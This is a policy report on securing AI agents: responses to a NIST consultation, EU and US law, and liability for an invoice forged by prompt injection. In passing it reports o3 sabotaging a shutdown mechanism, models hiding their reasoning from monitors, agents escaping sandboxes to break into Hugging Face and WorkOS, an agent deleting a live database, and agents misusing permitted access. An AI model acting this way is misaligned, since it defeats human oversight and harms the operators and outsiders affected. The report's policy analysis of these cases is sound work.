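The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, wanted much firmer rules. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) proposed that organisations treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has shown they can be trusted, and that people with no commercial interest in an agent assess its risks. It also proposed that permissions expire by default and that an agent need fresh human approval to create more agents than its owner has authorised. For higher-risk deployments, the institute wanted monitoring software to be able to shut an agent down without waiting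 for a person.

Anthropic and Mallah both cite the speed of change but reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic fears that rules written now will fit future agents badly. Mallah argues, in effect, that guidance must anticipate more capable systems because it takes so long to write and adopt. The delay to NIST's overlays gives some support to both views, since a control designed in 2025 and finished in 2027 may be out of date, and companies deploy agents without it in the meantime.

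Anthropic's objection is strong for rules about communication between agents, where designs vary widely and nobody knows which is safest. It is much weaker for rules such as "an agent must not be able to edit its own logs", which apply to almost any design.

The difficulty with CCIA's approach is that a regulator can require an outcome only if it can measure it. Anthropic reports that the field has no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved, and CCIA itself describes evaluation methods as "in their infancy". Until that changes, a requirement such as "resist prompt injection" would leave each company to choose its own test, and results in published benchmarks vary widely with the test. Better measurement would therefore help both camps, and Anthropic accepts that regulators might eventually include it in their rules.

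Hayum and colleagues take a position in between. They want standards that encourage developers to test against adaptive attackers, and voluntary guidelines for keeping records of agents' activity for a minimum period, such as 30 days. The records would cover metadata and behaviour but not the full content of conversations. Keeping them conflicts with contracts in which AI providers promise business customers to store nothing, which the customers want for privacy. But without records, investigators may be unable to reconstruct an attack.

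### Who decides when a person should step in?

All four submissions support human approval for some consequential actions. CCIA wants to reserve it for actions such as financial transfers and system changes, because approving every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent.

The joint guidance and Anthropic's submission differ on whether an agent may help decide when to ask a human. The agencies want system designers or operators to make that decision, not the agent. Anthropic trains its model Claude to stop and ask when it is unsure what the user wants, and argues that this can work better than blanket approval requests. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. This suggests that Claude has some awareness of difficulty, but doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. Hayum and colleagues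 describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, which gives its user only an illusion of oversight.

The two methods can work together. A fixed rule can require approval for every payment to a new account, while the model flags ambiguities that no rule covers. The rule has to take priority because an attacker may have hijacked the model.

Anthropic also found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval about twice as often as new users did, yet interrupted it more often. It concludes that experienced users had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This supports making agents easy to follow and interrupt. The finding may not apply to the office assistant, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but an accounts clerk who interrupts after a payment may be too late.

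Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent can use requests for human input to ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user.

### What should an agent's identity prove?

Most submissions on the subject recommended that agents have their own credentials, but they differed on what those credentials should show and who should issue them. Hayum and colleagues propose a cryptographic signature that ties an agent to its developer, model and scaffolding. It would work like the certificates browsers use to check websites, where a trusted organisation vouches for the site.

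Who can vouch depends on who controls each part of the agent:

- If a company offers a model only through its own service, it can confirm which model answered, but not what software a customer has built around it.
- If a cloud provider hosts an open model, the provider can confirm which model ran on its machines.
- If someone runs an open model on their own computer, they can change any part of the agent and misreport it, so nobody can reliably vouch for it without special hardware.

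Services that required such proof would exclude many agents that people run themselves. Hayum and colleagues accept this and suggest that relying on trusted intermediaries "could be a feature, not a bug".

Anthropic supports identifying agents to website owners, who could then decide how to treat them. But it warns that if intermediaries between agents and websites use this information to block or charge agents by default, honest developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since its own agents browse the web for customers. That incentive would exist anyway, because an agent that passes as a person would avoid the charge.

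Mallah cares most about finding the person responsible. His proposed credential would show the agent's model, its authorised scope, and the person or organisation that controls the agent. He also wants companies that sell access to models to require basic registration from customers who run autonomous agents. This would help with accidents like the WorkOS leak, where the company learned who was behind the agent only because the researcher came forward. It would require more disclosure than Anthropic's proposal, and a criminal could still avoid it by running an open model.

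None of these designs would show that an agent is behaving properly, since a hijacked agent's credentials are still genuine. Hayum and colleagues suggest attaching a statement of the agent's purpose, so that monitors could check its actions against that purpose. If the office assistant's statement were "pays approved supplier invoices", a bulk download of customer records would stand out, but a payment on a forged invoice would look normal.

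### Harm without an attacker

NIST's January announcement included the risk that a model harms security by pursuing "misaligned objectives", even when nobody has attacked it. The four submissions treat this risk very differently.

Anthropic focuses on agents that work as designed, stay within their permissions and still do something the user never wanted. For example, an agent without email access might pass on a message by writing it into a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system might work out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read. Anthropic argues that NIST's frameworks have no category for such cases because they are built on the assumption that harm comes from an attacker or a person misusing the system. NIST's guide to incident response gives seven example incidents, and each begins with "an attacker". NIST listed misalignment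 as a risk in a 2024 draft on generative AI but left it out of the final version. Anthropic asks NIST for a shared vocabulary so that developers can describe and compare these failures.

Mallah is concerned about an agent that deliberately works against its operator, which he calls a "synthetic insider threat". Such an agent could gather data and credentials through a series of permitted actions, none of which would trigger an alarm. He argues that the ability to navigate a complex organisation would also help it evade the organisation's monitoring. He therefore wants evaluators to observe agents secretly, over long periods and in realistic conditions. As evidence that models resist control, he cites a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The result shows that a model could behave this way under test conditions, but it is weak evidence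 of how often agents do so in ordinary work, and o3 dates from 2025.

Hayum and colleagues also consider how to detect deliberate deception. A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. However, Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for suspicious reasoning taught it to hide the reasoning while the bad behaviour continued. A developer who trains a model to look harmless to the monitor may therefore make the monitor useless.

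CCIA says little about the subject. Its view is clearest in its comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026. Mallah cites Moltbook as proof that simple agents can together produce behaviour nobody designed, including a "religion" and new malware. In response to claims that such agents were becoming conscious, CCIA says that they match patterns and have no independent agency. It thinks the lesson of Moltbook is about exposed keys and weak access controls.

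These accounts are compatible because agents can coordinate in harmful ways whether or not they have anything like intentions, and weak access controls make the harm worse. In the Hugging Face break-in, four months after the submissions, agents coordinated through an improvised message board and exploited ordinary security failures such as a shared credential. Their coordination supports Mallah's argument for monitoring groups of agents as well as individual agents.

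The joint guidance covers both sides of this dispute. The agencies list deception and the pursuit of unintended goals among the behaviour risks, and most of their remedies are conventional limits on access, which an operator can apply without establishing why an agent might misbehave.

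## Which laws already apply to deployed agents?

The company that runs the office assistant already has legal duties to protect the data the assistant can reach, and the firms that built the model and the agent have duties of their own. Few of the laws mention agents, and most of the duties depend on what a company sells, which sector it works in or whose data it holds.

Suppose the company is a food wholesaler in the EU with 80 employees. It buys the assistant as an online service from an agent developer, which buys access to a language model from an American model developer. Several of the laws that will affect these three companies are only partly in force.

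| Law | Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Keep personal data secure | May 2018 |
| NIS2 | Manage cyber risks in listed sectors | October 2024, through national laws |
| AI Act | General-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
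| AI Act | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design of software products | 11 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | 1 January 2027 |

The EU moved the two high-risk dates in July 2026, when it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

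### What the AI Act requires of the model developer

The AI Act treats a language model separately from the agent around it. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to document the model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), in *Generally Speaking*, notes a partial exemption for open-source models. Under this rule, the wholesaler's agent developer can expect some of the information that CAISI asked about in its request, but the wholesaler itself has no right to get it from the model developer.

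Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Its answers to common questions about agents say that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

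Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to test it against attackers and to reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. The developer must also protect the model and the computers it runs on. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes cyber offence and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

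Article 55 concerns large-scale harm. If a forged invoice costs one wholesaler €40,000, that loss is not a systemic risk, and the model developer has not broken the Act just because its model followed instructions in the invoice. The same attack could be a systemic risk if it worked on thousands of companies that use the model.

### When does an agent count as high-risk?

An agent can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. These purposes include recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure, but not paying invoices. The 2026 amendments clarify that automation or efficiency alone does not make software a safety component. So although the office assistant can empty a bank account, it is not high-risk.

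The list protects people's health, safety and rights more than companies' money, with some odd results. A system that scores CVs, like the one in David C's example, would be high-risk. It is less clear whether the insurers' agents that decide claims would be, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims.

An agent's purpose can also change with a single request. If a manager at the wholesaler tells the assistant to rank job applicants, the company is using it for a listed purpose. The privacy software company Secure Privacy points out that a deployer who repurposes a system like this takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. The Act doesn't say whether one improvised request counts as repurposing.

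The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several small agents that share a decision as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the decision among them, according to Secure Privacy. Having a person approve the result doesn't avoid the rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and that the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A separate exception covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people.

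Once the rules apply, the developer of a high-risk agent will have to build in logging, human oversight and protection against outsiders who try to manipulate its behaviour. The deployer will have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties match several measures that security researchers recommend for all agents, but the Act makes them binding only for the listed uses.

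The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Developers update agents often, so many agents would soon lose this exemption. But the Act doesn't specify whether swapping in a new model or adding a tool counts as a significant change.

Two AI Act duties already apply to the ordinary office assistant. The wholesaler must help its staff learn to use AI, though since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The agent developer must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explains that this notice has to come at the start of the first interaction, and that agents that communicate only with other machines don't need one. The assistant's emails to suppliers probably need the notice.

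Supervision, like the technology, is split between models and the agents built on them. The Commission's AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. Since the amendments, it also supervises most agents whose developer made the underlying model, and it can inspect offices in the EU and order a company to give access to its system. The developer of the wholesaler's agent uses someone else's model, so a national authority supervises both the agent and the wholesaler. An investigator asking why the assistant followed instructions in an invoice may need information from both levels.

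### Software products and online services

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027, manufacturers must base a product's design on a risk assessment. The product must have secure default settings, control access, limit its attack surface and record relevant activity. Manufacturers must also check third-party components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

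Secure defaults could be the most useful of these duties for an agent. A manufacturer that shipped a commercial agent with its sandbox off by default, as OpenClaw's is, would have trouble arguing that it had met this one.

The Act also forbids selling a product with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read strictly, this rule would ban the sale of any agent that reads text from strangers, because prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Manufacturers will probably argue that the rule refers to specific flaws they could repair, and that they can address prompt injection in the risk assessment by limiting what the agent can do. The text supports that reading, since it ties the requirements to the assessed risk, but it doesn't mention prompt injection.

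Whether the Act covers the office assistant depends on how the wholesaler gets it. If the developer supplies a desktop program, the Act covers the program and any remote processing by the developer that the program needs to work. If the wholesaler's staff use the same assistant through an ordinary web browser, it is a standalone online service and the Act does not cover it, even if it has the same permissions as the desktop version.

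A high-risk agent that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act both exempt some open-source agents. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an agent framework for free has no duties as a manufacturer. An organisation that supports such a project long term for commercial use has lighter duties than a manufacturer, such as having a security policy. If a company builds a paid product on the free framework, it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole product, including the code it did not write. A company that downloads the framework for its own use has no manufacturer to turn to. The AI Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition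 or need a notice to users.

### Essential services and personal data

The NIS2 directive regulates the organisation that depends on the software. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and food distribution, so it applies to the wholesaler with 80 employees. It generally would not apply to a competitor with 20 employees or to a law firm of any size.

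NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, including access control, backups, incident handling and checks on suppliers' security. Management must approve and supervise these measures. The directive does not mention agents, but if a wholesaler covered by NIS2 gives an AI assistant a payment key and a mailbox, the assistant is part of the systems the wholesaler must secure. The wholesaler should therefore be able to explain why it gave the assistant that access.

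NIS2 covers cloud computing providers, which can include companies that offer software online. A medium-sized agent developer may therefore have to secure its own operations even if the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover its product. But securing a company's operations is different from designing a product safely, and a small start-up may fall outside both laws.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to businesses of any size. Invoices and emails contain names and contact details, so the wholesaler must protect this data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. If the agent developer handles the data on the wholesaler's behalf, it has the same security duty. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act leave the GDPR's rules in place.

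This duty suits agents well because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes accidental loss and disclosure. If the assistant emails a customer list to a stranger, that is a breach whether an attacker tricked the assistant or it made a mistake.

In a 2023 case about hackers who stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also ruled that the organisation holding the data has to prove that its measures were appropriate. For the wholesaler, records of the assistant's permissions and approvals would be valuable evidence. A company whose assistant had permanent credentials for every mailbox would find this harder to prove, since short-lived, narrow credentials are widely available.

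The GDPR protects people's data, so it usually doesn't cover a payment of the wholesaler's money to a fraudster. It also exempts purely personal activities, such as running an agent on one's own mailbox. A programmer who publishes an agent's code but never handles the users' data has no security duty under the GDPR for what the agent does with that data.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

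Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine the developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first reported use came within weeks, when the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

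The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its questions included whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, and whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

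By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to people familiar with the plans. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. An investigation would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

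Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all. The companies have good arguments that it doesn't:

- The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
- A separate article exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.
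- According to OpenAI's report, a research model that it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

The arguments for applying the rules before release start with Article 55, which requires developers to address risks from a model's *development*. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission also considers a model's life cycle, and with it the developer's duties, to begin with the main training run. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

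*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and tests them against the Act's exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also concludes that unreleased models may fall under the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, but they doubt that the reporting duty will cover every future incident.

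The Act's exemption for testing does not extend to testing "in real world conditions". This exception probably does not cover OpenAI's agents, even though they reached real companies' servers, because the phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned for its agents to stay in a sandbox.

The companies' position is strongest for a model they never offered to anyone. It is much weaker for an agent running on a model already on sale in the EU, because that model is past the stage the exemption describes. The Commission could also avoid part of the dispute by asking whether a developer with several models on the market had an adequate process for managing risk. No court has ruled on these questions.

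For the wholesaler, the dispute changes little. Once a company runs an agent for real work, it is no longer testing before release.

### Why US computer-misuse law fits agents badly

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what one's authorisation allows, and obtaining information from it. An agent is not a legal person, so a court has to look for these elements in a human or a company.

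The law is easiest to apply to an outside attacker. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice to make the assistant send them the wholesaler's files intends to steal the files and has no right to them. A court could treat the assistant as the attacker's tool. Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which fits a false payment better.

When nobody told the agent to do what it did, both elements cause trouble:

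| Incident | Did a person intend the access? | Was the access authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | No | Yes, the agent had permission to write to it |
| A researcher's agent copies WorkOS records | No, according to the researcher | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No sign that staff wanted it, though they missed warnings | No |
| The office assistant uses a clerk's password on a supplier's website | Yes | By the clerk, but perhaps not by the website |

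The Act's offences for causing damage recklessly, or even without recklessness, still require that the person accessed the computer intentionally. A researcher who set up an insecure sandbox may have been reckless about the agent's escape without intending any access to WorkOS. If the researcher had noticed the break-in and let it continue, the case for intent would be much stronger.

Authorisation is hard to apply even when the user knows what the agent is doing. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used his valid login to search a licence plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court decided that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into the database and his improper purpose did not matter. By the same logic, an agent that misuses files it has permission to open is not hacking. Much of the harm that agents do is of this kind,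 including most confused deputy cases where no outsider is involved.

The last row of the table raises the question of whose permission counts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let a company collect data from their Facebook accounts. A federal appeals court held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users still agreed. The court added that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself break that law. A supplier could therefore bar the wholesaler's assistant from its website by giving clear notice, even if the clerk wants the assistant to use the site.

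Victims can also sue under the Act, but not for negligent software design, which would be an obvious claim against a developer whose agent accidentally breaks into someone's system. EU countries' criminal laws have a similar limit, since the 2013 directive behind them covers *intentional* access without right.

The narrowness is useful because if every accidental access were a crime, a programmer could be prosecuted when a coding agent tried the wrong web address. Criminal law is a poor way to make companies build better sandboxes, and security duties that apply regardless of intent are better suited to that purpose.

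### Consumer protection and sector rules in the US

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to secure their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly fills this gap because it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company deceives customers if, for example, it advertises that its agent ignores instructions in emails when its own tests show otherwise. Poor security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A practice can be unfair or deceptive even if the company didn't intend any harm.

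In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that this power covers data security, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times. But in 2018 another court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD, because the order demanded a "reasonable" security programme without saying what LabMD had to do. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this power, so it mainly uses the power to impose conditions after something has gone wrong.

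Some sectors have more specific rules, which fit agents to varying degrees. The security rule for health records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, so a hospital's agent clearly needs its own access decision. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers lenders, tax preparers and other financial firms that are not banks, limits users to the customer information they need and requires firms to log what users do. But it was evidently written without programs that do employees' jobs in mind, because it requires multi-factor login for any "individual" who accesses a system, and an agent with a static API key is not an individual.

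An American wholesaler would fall under neither rule. States including California and New York require reasonable security for certain kinds of personal data, such as Social Security numbers. As in Europe, these laws protect the people whose data a company holds, but don't require the company to protect its own money.

### What the frontier AI laws reach

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

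The law fits agents better than older laws do in two ways. It covers the internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight, so the European dispute about unreleased models hardly arises. It also doesn't require anyone to show what the model or its developer intended, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

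But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must address such risks before they materialise, but the law does not help a company whose assistant pays a forged invoice. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to large developers. Neither law regulates a company that develops or deploys agents unless it also trains a frontier model.

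### Duties by party

| Party | Main duties in the EU | Main duties in the US | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model; for the most capable models, manage systemic risks and protect the model | Honest claims; a published risk framework in California, and in New York from 2027 | Disputed reach over tests of unreleased models; ordinary fraud is too small to count |
| Agent developer | Notice that users are dealing with AI; GDPR security when handling customers' data; secure product design from December 2027 | Honest claims; no unfair security practices | Browser-only services fall outside the design duties; invoice payment is not a high-risk use |
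| Tool provider | GDPR security when handling personal data; secure design of commercial products from December 2027 | Honest claims; sector rules passed on by contract | Free open-source tools have almost no duties |
| Deployer | GDPR security; NIS2 in listed sectors; support for staff's AI skills; oversight of high-risk uses from December 2027 | Sector rules; state data security laws; FTC | Small firms outside listed sectors have no general duty beyond personal data |
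| Person running an agent privately | No intentional break-ins | No intentional break-ins | If the agent breaks in by accident, computer-misuse law may not apply |

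## Should agent security be mandatory, and who should be liable?

Most security advice for ordinary agents is voluntary. Trade associations in the United States want to keep it that way, while consumer and AI safety groups want binding rules. Governments can also act less directly, by putting security terms in their own contracts, changing who pays after a loss, or leaving insurers to demand precautions.

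### Arguments for voluntary guidance

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent checks on AI, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up. He expects any attempt to write perfect, permanent rules to fail, and prefers competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The record partly supports him. NIST's controls for agents are well behind schedule, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. But many agent failures are familiar kinds of mistakes. WorkOS left an internal tool open to the internet with a predictable credential, and Replit's agent could write to a live database during development, and rules against either mistake would not have gone out of date quickly.

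Another argument against mandates is that nobody has settled how to secure agents. This is a good reason not to legally require a minimum score on prompt injection tests, since developers would tune their models to the test. But it is a weak argument against requiring sandboxes or expiring credentials, because an inspector can check whether a product has them.

The third concern is cost. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that ACT, a trade association for app developers, was the only respondent to warn NIST directly that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. A €50,000 audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a firm that earns €500,000, but only 0.1% for a firm that earns €50 million. Exempting small firms from all requirements would leave a gap, because the harm an agent can do depends on its access, not its developer's size. The agent that copied WorkOS's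 records, for example, belonged to one researcher. Some controls also take little time, such as the AgentBound permission lists, which took about 20 minutes per tool server. A law could therefore exempt small firms from audits but still require the basic controls.

The Consumer Technology Association also pointed to the $450–650 billion a year that it expects agents to bring in by 2030. That forecast doesn't show how much of the revenue a security rule would put at risk.

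### Arguments for binding rules

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits for advanced AI. They argued that voluntary transparency is limited to what companies allow.

The best evidence for binding rules is that careless operators harm outsiders. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a break-in by agents it had not deployed, and the people in WorkOS's sales records had no control over the researcher's sandbox. A company already has a strong reason to protect its own bank account, but less reason to protect other people's data. The argument therefore supports rules against leaks and break-ins more than rules about a company's own payments. It also relies on individual cases, since nobody has measured the total harm agents do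 to outsiders.

Buyers also have trouble judging security. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the example of used cars, that sellers of good products lose out when buyers can't tell good from bad. A wholesaler choosing an office assistant faces this problem because the same model can resist attacks in one setting and fail in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and a firm with 80 employees can't test for this itself. This is a good reason to require published test results, though not necessarily a particular level of security.

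There is less evidence for the claim that companies ignore guidance. Some clearly use agents for sensitive work against the advice of five governments, and many open-source tool servers rely on static keys. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, reports that only 34% of enterprises have security controls specific to AI, but gives no source for the figure. None of this evidence distinguishes companies that rejected the advice from those that never saw it or couldn't work out where to start.

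### Minimum security requirements

A minimum requirement forbids the sale or use of an agent that lacks certain protections. It helps buyers who can't judge security, and it stops sellers from undercutting competitors by leaving those protections out. A short list could require that the sandbox is on by default, that credentials expire, and that the agent can't change its own permissions or logs. These rules don't depend on how a model behaves, so they would still apply if the model changed.

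Under a mandate, companies may do only the minimum, and someone has to check that they comply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a plan for governing frontier AI, points out that a check before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out. The institute thinks a government could assess the roughly five frontier laboratories itself. There are far too many agent developers for that, so a rule for them would have to rely on spot checks, companies' own declarations and penalties after a failure.

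### Procurement terms

A government can also set conditions for the products it buys. These bind only companies that want government business, but a seller that meets them may find it cheaper to give all its customers the same product. An agency can change the conditions without waiting for a legislature.

On 6 March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft clause for contracts for AI capabilities. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included a definition of "American AI Systems". According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), it had six core obligations, such as disclosing every AI system used to carry out the contract, and GSA could have added it to existing contracts as well as new ones. It would also have overridden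 the seller's own licence terms on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

GSA published a narrower version on 17 June, but it is still a proposal. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) says the new clause concerns contractors that process government data through large language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development among the clause's subjects.

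GSA rewrote its draft in just over three months, which suggests that procurement terms can keep up with the technology better than laws can. The new focus on data covers only some of the risks of agents. An agency that let an assistant pay invoices would also need terms on spending limits, approvals and recovering misdirected payments.

### Who should pay for a forged invoice?

Liability law changes incentives by deciding who bears a loss. Suppose an attacker sends the wholesaler a copy of a real supplier's invoice with a new account number and hidden instructions to treat the change as already approved. The office assistant follows them and pays the attacker €40,000. The wholesaler, the agent developer and the model developer could each have prevented the loss.

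Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful.

As an invented example, suppose the wholesaler has a 5% chance each year of this €40,000 loss, which makes the expected loss €2,000 a year. Suppose also that the agent developer can add a check on new account numbers that stops nine out of ten such payments and costs €100 a year per customer. The check would reduce the expected loss to €200, saving the wholesaler €1,800 a year on average.

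Both fault-based and strict liability give the developer a reason to add the check. Under fault-based liability, a developer that leaves it out owes an average of €2,000 per customer per year. A developer that includes it owes nothing, and the wholesaler bears the remaining €200 in losses. Under strict liability, adding the check cuts the developer's average yearly cost per customer from €2,000 to €300, with €100 for the check and €200 for the losses it misses. The developer would probably pass some of that cost on in its price.

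Fault-based and strict liability give developers different incentives when carelessness is hard to prove. If customers could prove it in only one case in 25, leaving out the check would cost the developer an average of €80 under fault-based liability, less than the €100 for adding it. This is a serious problem for agents because the developer often holds the logs and experts still disagree about what good protection looks like. Strict liability can make customers less careful, however, since a wholesaler that expects full compensation has less reason to phone its supplier about a new account number.

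The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the case of the forged invoice, which party that is depends on what went wrong.

| Cheapest way to prevent the payment | Result under fault-based liability | Result if the agent developer is strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler leaves on a check that came with the product | The wholesaler bears the loss and has a reason to leave the check on | The developer pays, unless the law reduces compensation for a customer's own carelessness |
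| The agent developer adds a check that the product lacks | The developer pays if the wholesaler can prove that a careful developer would have added one | The developer pays without that proof and has a reason to add the check |
| The model developer repairs a known flaw that makes one version obey hidden text | The model developer pays if the wholesaler can trace the payment to the flaw and the law allows the claim | The agent developer pays, then tries to recover the money from the model developer or changes models |

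Strict liability for the agent developer works best when the product lacks a protection. It can also work when the flaw is in the model, because the agent developer deals directly with the model developer and can negotiate over security. It works badly when the customer switched off a protection, unless the law takes the customer's carelessness into account.

Contracts often determine who pays before any of this reasoning applies. Many software companies cap what they owe at a year's fees. If the assistant costs €200 a month, the wholesaler could recover at most €2,400 of its €40,000 loss. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract, which makes a claim against the model developer difficult. A start-up with few assets can't pay for a large loss under either rule, so liability does little to restrain it unless it must carry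 insurance.

The wholesaler's bank may be able to prevent the payment more cheaply than any of the three. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. This would catch many forged invoices, provided the assistant stops when it receives a warning. The check is free, but businesses can opt out when they submit payments in bulk, and a wholesaler that has opted out for its Friday payment run doesn't get the warnings.

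Outsiders need a different default rule on liability. If the assistant sends customers' details to a stranger, those customers know the wholesaler but probably not the companies that supply its software. If they could claim from the wholesaler first, and the wholesaler could then recover the money from its suppliers, they would not have to work out which company caused the leak.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

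The revised directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It also covers online services, so it applies to the office assistant even when people use it through a web browser, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply in that case. Free software that developers supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.

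The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. Several provisions matter for agents:

- A product can be defective because of weak cybersecurity, and the manufacturer's responsibility continues while it controls updates.
- If a defective model causes the harm, its developer can be liable as the maker of a component, alongside the agent developer.
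- An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the injured person's own carelessness can.
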